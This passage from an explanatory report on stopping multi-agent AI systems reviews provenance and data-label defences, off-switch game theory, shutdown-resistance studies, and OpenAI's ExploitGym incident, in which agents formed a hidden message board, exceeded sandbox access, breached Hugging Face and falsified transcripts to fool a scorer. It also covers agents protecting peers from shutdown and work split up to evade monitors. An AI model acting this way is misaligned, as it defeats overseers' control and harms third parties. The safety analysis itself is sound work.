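Zheng and colleagues then asked who was responsible for each control. Across four protocols, they found that only one security control, Agent Network Protocol's identity check, had both a responsible party and working enforcement. No protocol assigned responsibility for the bridge.

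Protocol maintainers could reasonably argue that whoever builds a bridge should secure it. In one disputed MCP case, the maintainers regarded the reported behaviour as intended, but companies using the software still needed protection from it. Until standards settle the question, the refund company should take responsibility for any bridge it installs. It should name someone who can inspect the bridge's records and shut the bridge down, since an order sent through either protocol may not reach it.

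### Can a control track where data came from?

AGATE, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, tries to preserve some of the information lost between steps. It runs in the software around the agent and asks two separate questions before a consequential request: who authorised this action, and where did its data come from? It works as follows:

1. An operator specifies, outside the agent's conversation, which tools the agent may use, which files need protection and which destinations are trusted.
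2. When the agent reads something, AGATE stores fingerprints of short passages along with their source.
3. When the agent requests an action, AGATE looks for the operator's permission or a genuine approval. By default, an approval covers one exact request, expires after 30 minutes and allows three uses.
4. AGATE separately compares the outgoing data with the stored fingerprints and applies the operator's rules about which data may go where.

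In the refund company, AGATE could refuse the message with the bank details if it observed both the file store and the mail account, even though the e-mail agent has permission to send messages. A note claiming that the manager had approved the message would not change the refusal, because AGATE accepts approvals only from the operator's settings or the software that runs the agent.

The researchers tested AGATE with simulated business tools in 12 attack scenarios. When the operator had approved 22 tools in advance, most denials came from the data checks, which made 23 of the 28, while the authority check made 5. With no tools approved, the authority check made 11 of 19. One attack can produce several denials, so these figures don't show how many attacks AGATE prevented.

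The data check also failed in an important case. AGATE refused a request to delete e-mails permanently, but the agent then sent a changed version that no longer matched the stored content, and this version reached the simulated deletion tool. Although matching text can show that data came from a particular source, the lack of a match doesn't rule that source out.

A comparison between two platforms is weaker evidence for AGATE's blocking than it appears. The agent called the target tool in all 12 scenarios on OpenCode, where AGATE could only record problems, and in 2 on DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block requests. One of those 2 calls was legitimate. But only the agent on OpenCode received the instruction that carried the scenario's content, so the difference may reflect what the agents were told as much as what AGATE blocked.

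Legitimate work often moves data between places too. In six of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios, AGATE denied at least one request. Of the eight denials, five involved ordinary reuse of file contents, two came from mistaken matches of file names, and one correctly applied the operator's rule. The study did not measure how many of these tasks the agent still completed.

### Does following data between agents stop more attacks?

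Hegelich and colleagues compared three defences for coding agents on 12 attacks, each with five stages, and 12 harmless workflows. The defences differ in how much they remember:

- **Separate checks** compare each action with a list of the tools, folders and websites that the task needs. They don't take earlier actions into account. The researchers wrote an ideal list for the tasks, so mistakes in the list could not explain the result.
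- **A simple lock** blocks changes to files, commands and network access once the agent has read anything sensitive or anything from outside.
- **Labels that follow data** record how trustworthy each file's source is and whether the file is sensitive. An agent that reads a file takes on the stricter of its own labels and the file's, and passes them on to any file it writes.

At the refund company, the customer file would be sensitive, so the billing agent, its note and the e-mail agent would each become sensitive in turn. The system would then block the e-mail agent from sending anything out.

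| Defence | Attacks blocked | 95% interval | Harmless workflows blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 8 of 12 (67%) | 35–90% | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0–26% |
| Simple lock | 12 of 12 (100%) | 74–100% | 10 of 12 (83%) | 52–98% |
| Labels that follow data | 12 of 12 (100%) | 74–100% | 0 of 12 (0%) | 0–26% |

The simple lock blocked every workflow that began with outside material, such as a bug report. Only two workflows, neither of which used outside material, could continue. Labels distinguished more cases, so an agent that had summarised a bug report could still edit local files and run isolated tests, but not use the network.

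Twelve cases leave a lot of uncertainty. A defence that blocks only 73.5% of such attacks would block all 12 about once in 40 tests (0.735¹² ≈ 0.025), and one that wrongly blocks one harmless workflow in five would block none of 12 about 7% of the time. The intervals also depend on the cases being a random sample, but the researchers wrote the cases and built the winning defence. In a larger test of single actions, their system blocked 124 of 132 attacks at first, and all 132 only after they added rules for the gaps the first test revealed.

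The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of joining records. Separate checks missed four attacks, but in two the problem was in the contents of a single file. Unlike the other defences, the separate checks didn't inspect file contents, so a better file scanner might have caught both attacks without any memory of earlier actions. The other two misses depended more clearly on a sequence. In one, the agent used a permitted command after reading untrusted text. In the other, sensitive data passed from one agent to another through a shared file and was then sent to an approved website. Only this last attack closely resembles the one in the refund company.

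The system with labels was fast enough for practical use. It took a median of 0.27 milliseconds per step, and the time needed to update its records did not grow over sequences of up to 50 steps. However, the tests used prepared requests in software that the researchers could fully observe. A company whose agents work through several outside services would first have to get labels from all of them.

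### What does it cost to join records?

Joining records creates a privacy risk. A log that connects the file store, the payment account and the mail account could show who received a refund, where they bank and what they wrote to the company. It could also help an attacker by revealing file locations and earlier security failures. Hegelich and colleagues reduce this risk by splitting each entry into a short header for routine monitoring and details encrypted under a separate key that the agents don't have. Investigators can recover the full record after an incident, but whoever holds the key can still read everything.

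Organisational boundaries limit which logs a company can combine. The partner company may refuse to share its logs, or its contracts with its own customers may forbid it. It could instead share only labels, such as "contains bank details". The refund company would then have to trust the partner to label the data correctly, because it couldn't tell sensitive data with a missing label from harmless data.

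False alarms also become more likely when a control follows data through many steps. Under Hegelich and colleagues' rules, an agent that has read one sensitive file can't use the network until the system has removed the sensitive material or a person has cleared it. At the refund company, the e-mail agent could no longer send ordinary refund notices after reading the billing agent's note. If staff had to clear hundreds of such cases, they might pay as little attention as the testers who approved dangerous commands in Claude Code.

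A complete record doesn't guarantee a timely stop either. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 conversations. In some, a user had split a harmful goal into requests that each looked innocent. The best monitors distinguished these conversations from harmless ones with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But all of them were poor at timing the first alarm, which should come after the agent first commits to a harmful step and before the goal is complete. An earlier alarm interrupts the agent before it has done anything wrong, and a later one can't prevent the harm. A language model generated much of each conversation, including the tools' replies, so monitors might perform differently on real records.

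A joined record can become a single-point control, a safeguard that depends on one switch, gate, monitor or person. If it fails, several environments lose protection at once, unless another control works independently. AGATE also stores at most 20,000 passage fingerprints and discards the oldest when it needs space, so a long-running agent could send out data whose origin is no longer on record.

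The company also has to decide what happens when the control can't reach a decision, for example because a gateway has lost contact with a permission's issuer. In the version tested on DeepSeek Harness, AGATE refuses the request. Another version lets tools on an approved list continue and refuses the rest, while a version that only monitors lets everything through. An attacker who could change AGATE's own records might be able to bypass the company's choice. Zhang and colleagues tried to test whether an agent could reach those records, but they looked in the wrong location, so it is still unknown whether one can.

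## Can agents that would each accept a stop fail to stop as a group?

An agent may act without waiting for a person's decision, even when every control works and the person is ready to answer. Whether it has a reason to do so can depend on what it expects other agents to do. Researchers study this problem with game theory, the mathematics of choices that affect one another. In their models, agents that would each wait for a person when working alone sometimes all act without waiting when they work together.

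### One agent and an off switch

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the simplest case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much a person would value it. It has three choices:

- **Act.** The robot goes ahead and gives the person no chance to stop it.
- **Switch off.** Nothing happens, which is worth 0.
- **Defer.** The robot proposes the action and waits. The person either allows it or switches the robot off.

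Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 to the person, with equal probability, and only she knows which.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8) | 1 |
| Switch off | | 0 |
| Defer | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 | 5 |

Deferring is best because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. If the robot already knew that the action was worth 10, deferring would also be worth 10, and the robot would gain nothing by leaving the switch in place. Deferring is worthwhile because the robot is uncertain about what the person wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) also finds that an agent must be uncertain about the person's preferences to have a reason not to disable its switch.

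The calculation assumes that the robot values exactly what the person values, that she knows what the action is worth, that she always decides correctly, and that getting her answer loses no value. If she makes the wrong decision with probability p, deferring is worth 5 − 9p, which is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than about 44% of the time. Even if she never made a mistake, acting would be better if the delay reduced the value of deferring by more than 4.

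Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how much uncertainty an agent needs when its estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve. It prefers to wait, or is indifferent, when:

**|μ| ≤ σ² ÷ 2β**

Here μ is the average value the agent expects, the variance σ² measures its uncertainty, and β measures how often the person makes mistakes. With β = 1, she approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time, and she makes mistakes less often as the stakes rise.

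If σ² and β are both 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects an action to be worth 0.48 waits for the human's decision. One that expects 0.6 acts without waiting, and one that expects −0.6 switches itself off. An agent that is willing to wait is called "corrigible".

### Two agents and one manager

Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. Both agents choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch off, and they cannot communicate. The agents and the person all receive the same payoff, so neither agent gains at the other's expense. But the agents may disagree about what each action is worth, and each knows what the other believes. The person knows the true values but sometimes chooses wrongly.

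In the main example, a company is considering two advertising campaigns. Each agent controls one campaign and can launch it without the marketing manager's approval, ask her to decide, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, so the company earns 40% of what the first would have earned alone plus 60% of what the second would have earned alone. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Both variances and β equal 1.

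The table lists the value that each agent expects from every combination, with agent 1's estimate first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

The agents reach a bad outcome as follows:

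1. If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. Agent 2 would do the same if agent 1 scrapped its campaign. Each agent therefore accepts the manager's control when it is the only one active.
2. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to launch, because 0.41 is more than 0.39.
3. Agent 2 can predict this. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too.
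4. If agent 2 launches, agent 1 still prefers launching (−0.10) to waiting (−0.18).

If both launch, neither can do better by changing only its own choice. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, the only one in this game in which the agents choose without randomising. Both agents bypass the manager, although each has a higher expected payoff if both wait (0.39 and 0.40).

Agent 1 launches its campaign to guard against mistakes by the manager. If it waits while agent 2 launches, she can choose to run both campaigns or only the second. Agent 1 expects the second campaign to lose money if run alone, and its own launch prevents her from choosing that option.

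The formula for a single agent explains why adding a second agent matters so much. When agent 2 launches, agent 1's decision adds only 0.4 × (u₁ − u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two campaigns. Agent 1's average contribution is then 0.384, a fifth less than the 0.48 it expected from its campaign alone. But the variance falls by about two-thirds, from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the limit for waiting from 0.5 to 0.16. Because 0.384 is above the new limit, agent 1 is now too confident about its contribution to wait.

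The formula gives the same result over a wider range than the table's example, where the margins are small and 0.48 is close to the single-agent limit of 0.5. If each agent expects its own campaign to be worth from just above 0.3 up to 0.5, and the other's to be worth the same amount below zero, launching together is an equilibrium, though not always the only one.

### When do agents keep waiting?

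Agents that would each wait if they were alone also wait as a group if the total value of their actions is the sum of the individual values. Agent 2's choice then changes the value of all three of agent 1's choices by the same amount, so agent 1 has no reason to choose differently. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents.

Even a small departure from addition can change the result. Suppose a refund and an e-mail explaining it are worth 0.15 more together than separately, because the customer doesn't need to call. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 would wait if it were working alone, because the limit for acting is 0.5. If the other agent acts, the expected value rises to 0.55, so the first agent acts too. Agrawal and colleagues report the same kind of failure under several other ways of combining values and call it the norm. Their conference paper plots only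 one of these, so the claim needs fuller support.

The result also depends on the person making mistakes. If she always chose the best available option, waiting could never be worse than acting, because it would only give her more options. Agent 1 in the advertising example would have no reason to launch first. Real people do make mistakes, as the volunteers did in Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment. In the model, her errors are random and become less likely as the stakes rise, but real reviewers may not follow that pattern.

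For this failure to occur, the agents must also be able to bypass the manager. If a tool gateway refused every launch she had not approved, the agents could only wait or scrap their campaigns. They would still disagree, but they could no longer act on it by going around her.

When the people in charge have competing interests, agents may act before receiving human guidance even if nobody makes a mistake. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues give the example of two countries whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human guidance and 3 if both act immediately. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting together and acting together are both equilibria. With these payoffs, a system has reason to act only if it estimates that the other is more than two-thirds likely to act.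 A credible assurance that the other system will wait could prevent the failure.

In the advertising example, assuring agent 1 that agent 2 will wait wouldn't be enough, since agent 1 would still prefer to launch. Agrawal and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for waiting together, or dividing work so that the values of their actions roughly add up. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025), which presents an earlier model, found that designers could make agents accept control in particular cases by giving them suitable beliefs about the game and about how rational the person is. Such beliefs can be written into an equation, but it is much harder to give a language model a precise belief.

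Both versions of the two-agent model leave out much of how real agents work together. An orchestrator usually acts before its sub-agents and can send them messages, and agents can change their beliefs as they observe one another. Agrawal and colleagues say such features could ease the problem or make it worse. For example, an agent that moves first could show it is willing to wait, but an agent that can send messages could mislead the others.

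### How is this different from an order that never arrives?

When a gateway misses an order, the agents behind it may be willing to stop, and better delivery solves the problem. In the advertising example, the manager is available and her instructions would reach the agents, but both launch without asking her. A faster connection would not help, because the failure comes from the agents' reasons for acting.

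The two failures can look the same in a payment log. Suppose the refund company requires approval for every refund, but two agents pay without it. If a faulty connection lost their approval requests and the software treated silence as consent, the company should repair the connection and change that rule. If the agents skipped the request because each expected the other to pay first if it waited, the company should remove their ability to pay without approval, or change what they gain by paying first.

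### What have experiments found?

In the game, agents calculate the best choice from stated beliefs. Language models may not behave that way, and experiments have mostly examined how one agent interferes with another's shutdown, which is a different problem.

*Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff, 23 September 2026) tested 17 models and found that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of multi-agent runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. These figures come from press accounts in Financial Express and the German trade publication etailment (*KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche*, 2026). An average over 17 models can also hide large differences between them.

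According to etailment, the rate depended heavily on the situation:

| Change in the situation | Effect on interference |
|---|---|
| More agents took part | Increased |
| The shutdown seemed more final | Increased |
| The instructions explicitly forbade interference | Decreased, but did not disappear |
| The agent due for shutdown was unfamiliar | Decreased |
| The setting presented shutdown as routine | Decreased considerably |
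| The agents had an unrelated task | Almost disappeared |
| The agents' own task triggered the shutdown | Increased again |

Most agents in a company have work to do, and the study's result for agents with an unrelated task suggests that the billing agent would rarely interfere with another agent's shutdown while it was paying refunds. Agents whose own task included shutting down others interfered more often. An orchestrator is in that position if its language model decides whether to pass a shutdown on to its sub-agents. Conventional software could send the signal instead, so that the stop doesn't depend on the model's decision.

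In the spring of 2026, researchers at two University of California campuses found that all seven models they tested sometimes protected other models from shutdown (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). In a separate experiment, *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* tested whether four models were more likely to resist their own shutdown when another model was present. The rate of resistance rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Responses varied widely, however, and the study describes one group of models as fully compliant.

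These results are consistent with the idea that tests of single agents can miss what happens in groups. They don't confirm the game's explanation, because the researchers did not measure what the models expected to gain, and the game doesn't include one model protecting another from shutdown.

### Do the results depend on artificial scenarios?

The dispute over prompt wording began with tests of single agents. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, reported that several models sometimes prevented their own shutdown to finish a simple task, in some cases up to 97% of the time. Some did so even when explicitly instructed not to interfere, and the rate changed with the wording and emphasis of the instructions.

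Critics replied that the models might have been confused about which instruction mattered more. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, an analysis that BlueDot attributes to Google DeepMind researchers, concluded that the test's results had too many other possible explanations to be good evidence of self-preservation. In Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, the psychologist Peter Marshall notes that resistance disappeared in one experiment when the instructions gave shutdown priority over the task, but some persisted in a much larger one, and he considers the reason an open question. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that the results for twelve of the models in Schlatter and colleagues' study could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

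Kahn describes a later Google DeepMind study, which found that scheming for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of achieving a goal. The study also found that companies' own prompts almost never contain such language. Dawn Song, who led the research on the seven models, replied that her team's prompts did not contain it either. The September study went further in avoiding a conflict between goals, since, according to etailment, its agents had no task to finish before the shutdown and only had to examine their surroundings.

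These replies answer objections to the wording of the prompts better than objections to the artificial setting. Companies rarely run an agent with nothing to do except look around, and the September study found that an unrelated task almost eliminated interference. Song's team repeated part of its work with agent software that companies use, and one Gemini model still frequently protected the other model, but the researchers had invented the scenario. Financial Express cautions that the September results don't show that current systems would resist a shutdown in the real world. In one real incident involving a swarm of agents, the concern was closer to the opposite. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* finds no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

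Song says her team doesn't know why the models protect one another. Possible explanations include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, safety training that makes models too broadly averse to harm, and a real tendency to preserve other models. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions might be enough for a model playing a role, but a model that treats shutdown as harm might need different training.

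## What happened when real agent systems had to be stopped?

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut off their access without knowing who was running them. OpenAI could have shut the agents down, but it didn't realise they were its own until a week later. Both companies have published accounts, and outside researchers have examined the agents' records, so the attempts to stop them are documented from the first warning to the last shutdown.

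### What the agents were supposed to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI (2026) ran the test without the classifiers that normally block high-risk cyber activity, and used models that refused fewer requests for such activity. The agents also lacked the automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its commercial products.

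*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what went wrong. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 agent transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

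Many ExploitGym tasks were impossible, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but downloaded software packages through the same internal service, and they discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. Of tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 joined this message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

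Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, although OpenAI had first said they were trying to get its solutions. The agents had already worked out answers that would have passed, but they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, a check that OpenAI had not set up.

### Missed chances to stop the agents

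According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the breach:

- **26 May.** Agents in a training run gained internet access that they were not supposed to have. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the package service to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
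- **5 July.** The agents had overloaded the package service. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it, took it offline and revoked their credentials.
- **7 July.** After repairs, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.

Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon. OpenAI had deleted the old messages and blocked the routes it knew about, but some of the new agents ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board was in use. The override of 5 July removed the agents' access to one compromised service but did not change what the model had learned to try.

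Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance at the time. The people who had seen the evidence were therefore not always the ones making the decisions. The warnings may also have been easier to dismiss because ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so some suspicious activity is normal.

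OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that examines agents' reasoning, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the alert of 27 June did not lead to a stop.

### How the attack spread and then shrank

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, an agent obtained internal information from Hugging Face's production systems. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it on the message board, and hundreds more switched to the new target. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it.

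Stopping the agent that made the discovery would have achieved little after that, because the others already had its findings. Agents also handed over whole projects. The agent that had started the message board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of agents. Stopping only the original agent would have left its project running under the newcomer.

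At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents the researchers identified as the main coordinators of the attack were no longer running. Nobody has established why, but Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents stopped them, because agents from two batches with different starting times ended together. They did not check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.

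Whatever the cause, activity fell sharply well before Hugging Face cut the agents off, so its defences cannot explain the whole decline. The remaining agents were still dangerous. OpenAI's timeline shows that they collected more of Hugging Face's credentials on the afternoon of 12 July and copied private source code shortly after midnight. Over the whole attack, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

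### How Hugging Face stopped the intrusion

Hugging Face noticed the attack when software that uses language models to sort security alerts connected several signals that together pointed to an intrusion. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then closed the weaknesses the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

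*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the agent between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, an average of about 163 an hour. The period begins before the breach because it includes preparation on other companies' systems. The count covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and many of them may have had no harmful effect.

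Hugging Face also had trouble working out what the agents had done. It first sent the attack records to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. This slowed the investigation until the company switched to a model it could run on its own machines. It says it then finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

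Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems, though it needed help to close one of their routes, which ran through a customer's environment at the cloud provider Modal. It could not shut the agents down. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents carried on after losing access. One assumed the error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered. Another posted on the message board that its credential no longer worked.

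When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model had powered the agents. Perez notes that stopping the attack relied on a private firm's own defences, not on any law written for AI.

### How OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with OpenAI's own package service. The alert concerned a separate set of attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure, and nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert.

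During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and regained administrator access using material earlier agents had left behind.

OpenAI's timeline gives the times of the alert and the first stops, but not when someone decided to stop the runs. The five and a half hours therefore include the time spent investigating, and it isn't possible to calculate how many effects committed after the decision.

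On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another outside service. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that the company had already replaced two of them after the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies identified the source of the attack by comparing the partial evidence each had.

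OpenAI then had to find everything the agents had created or could still use. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 storage areas that had carried messages, and blocked ExploitGym from starting again. By 23 July, staff reported that all work involving the research model's family had ended. On 29 July, they found and shut down another version of the model that was still in use. OpenAI describes that version as low-traffic, but the company had wrongly believed for six days that the shutdown was complete.

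OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if its new monitoring raises an alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the 30-minute rule had covered the alert of 19 July, a pause would have been due well before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43, though staff would still have had to find all the relevant runs. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations by the type of work, agent or test, which suggests that its earlier means of stopping them were incomplete.

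### How reliable are these accounts?

The description of OpenAI's response comes from OpenAI alone. Wijk and colleagues did not examine that response, the effectiveness of the company's safeguards or anything that happened after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

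They needed that access because nobody could read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, even though some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. The researchers caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified. The falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

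The reduced safeguards also make the incident weaker evidence about ordinary products. OpenAI says the protections on its commercial systems would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not test this. The reduced safeguards had nothing to do, however, with the advice to let the June run continue, or with the version of the model that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

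The incident also doesn't show agents resisting a human order to stop. Most of the agents disappeared before anyone at OpenAI knew there was an attack, so there was no order to resist. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that discussed falsifying their transcripts meant to fool the automatic scorer, not the people supervising them.

### How do other cases compare?

Three other cases from 2026 also involve unauthorised activity by AI systems, but much less is clear about how each one stopped.

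| Case | When it began | Who noticed | Who could stop it | When it stopped | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face could block access, and OpenAI could end the agents | 13 July, at Hugging Face | Why many agents ended on 12 July |
| Activity inside OpenAI | By 12 May, when an agent first left a message for others | OpenAI staff, from late May | OpenAI | First stops on 19 July, last known shutdown on 29 July | When responders decided to stop the runs |
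| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Not established | Not established | The institute, which ran the tests | Not established | How long the activity lasted |
| Breaches disclosed by Anthropic | April | Not established | Not established | Not established | Whether agents worked together |
| Access to Australian Medicare | June | Not established | Not established | Not established | Whether several agents took part |

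The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. In one case, the Cooperative AI Foundation recounts, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured a volunteer maintainer of public software to accept a harmful change. Instances of the model also coordinated across runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created. These interactions make it a multi-agent case, although the institute was not testing a team of agents.

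As a rough estimate from the institute's figures, ending each of the ten runs immediately after its first unsanctioned action would have prevented at most nine of the 19 actions. Preventing the other ten would have required a control that acted beforehand. Ending a run also would not have closed the accounts it had created, so later agents could have continued to use them.

The other two cases are evidence of delayed discovery, not of failed coordination or a failed stop. In July, Anthropic disclosed breaches that dated back to April. The June access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, became known only months later.

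In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an earlier case in which a hacking group had used Claude for an espionage campaign. The group divided the work among sub-agents so that each part looked harmless, and Anthropic's monitoring missed the overall campaign. Unlike the operator in the Hugging Face case, which wanted to stop its agents as soon as it understood what they were doing, the hackers wanted theirs to continue, so the model's provider or the targets had to stop the agents.

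### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez looked for a broader pattern in some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. The October 2026 version of the study retains 1,213 of them, and Perez found no stop in roughly 80%, or about 970. Among incidents where a stop had been possible but did not happen, those involving informational, economic or societal harms mostly lacked someone with the legal or institutional authority to stop the system, while those involving physical harms or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical ability to do so.

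Two language models from different laboratories independently classified the incidents, following a protocol that Perez had fixed in advance. Fixing the rules first made it harder to adjust them to produce a preferred result, and using two models reduced the effect of either one's biases. But both models can make the same mistake. If a news report omits that an engineer switched a system off, both may record that nobody stopped it, so their agreement would not show that the report was complete.

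The 80% figure may also overstate how often people fail to stop dangerous systems, because a fault that someone stops before it causes harm is unlikely to be reported. Suppose 1,000 systems malfunction and people stop 900 of them in time. The other 100 cause harm and appear in the news, and people eventually stop 20 of those. A study of the news reports would find no stop in 80% of incidents, although only 80 of the 1,000 systems, or 8%, were never stopped. Reports also miss incidents that haven't been disclosed, which could make the figure too low. For example, anyone collecting incidents in May 2026 would have missed the breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July.

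Deciding whether someone could have stopped the system is even harder, because it means judging something that did not happen. The answer depends on who had access to the system, what they knew and how the system worked, and a short news report may include none of this. Once the harm is known, people can also easily believe that someone should have recognised the warning signs.

The Hugging Face incident shows how much a judgement about human control can change as evidence emerges. On 16 July, it was unclear from Hugging Face's disclosure whether anyone could stop the agents at their source. Five days later, OpenAI made clear in a statement that it had been running them. Only the technical report of 26 August revealed that on 27 June staff had considered whether to stop a run and advised against it.

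That history only partly fits Perez's finding about agentic systems. OpenAI did lack some technical ability, since it overlooked one version of the model and is still developing tools to halt evaluations across the company. On 27 June, however, its staff knew which evaluation was responsible and could recommend stopping it, but they misjudged the danger.

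## How can a stop be tested, and how can an operator know that it worked?

In July 2026, OpenAI believed for six days that it had stopped all work by one family of models, until staff found another version still running. A company can look for such gaps before an emergency by stopping its agents in test accounts, where no real money moves and no customer receives an e-mail, and checking what happened after the stop order.

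### A test procedure

For the refund run, a test could go like this:

1. **List what has to stop.** The testers write down every agent, every permission and who granted it, every queue, timer and reservation that can hold unfinished work, and every point where an effect commits.
2. **Define failure in advance.** Khan fixed a yes-or-no criterion before each of his framework tests. The refund company could use "a refund or notice commits after the order".
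3. **Record a normal run.** The testers need to know what the agents would have done without a stop.
4. **Issue the stop at many different moments.** Some stops should come while agents are planning, and others while payments are in progress.
5. **Break only the path that carries the order.** In some trials, the order reaches only some agents or gateways.
6. **Count effects where they commit.** The testers read the records of the payment provider and the mail service instead of relying on the agents' reports.
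7. **Restart and check again.** The testers restart the agents, the gateways and the server that stores permissions, and check that nothing resumes. They then lift the stop and check that unfinished work continues correctly.

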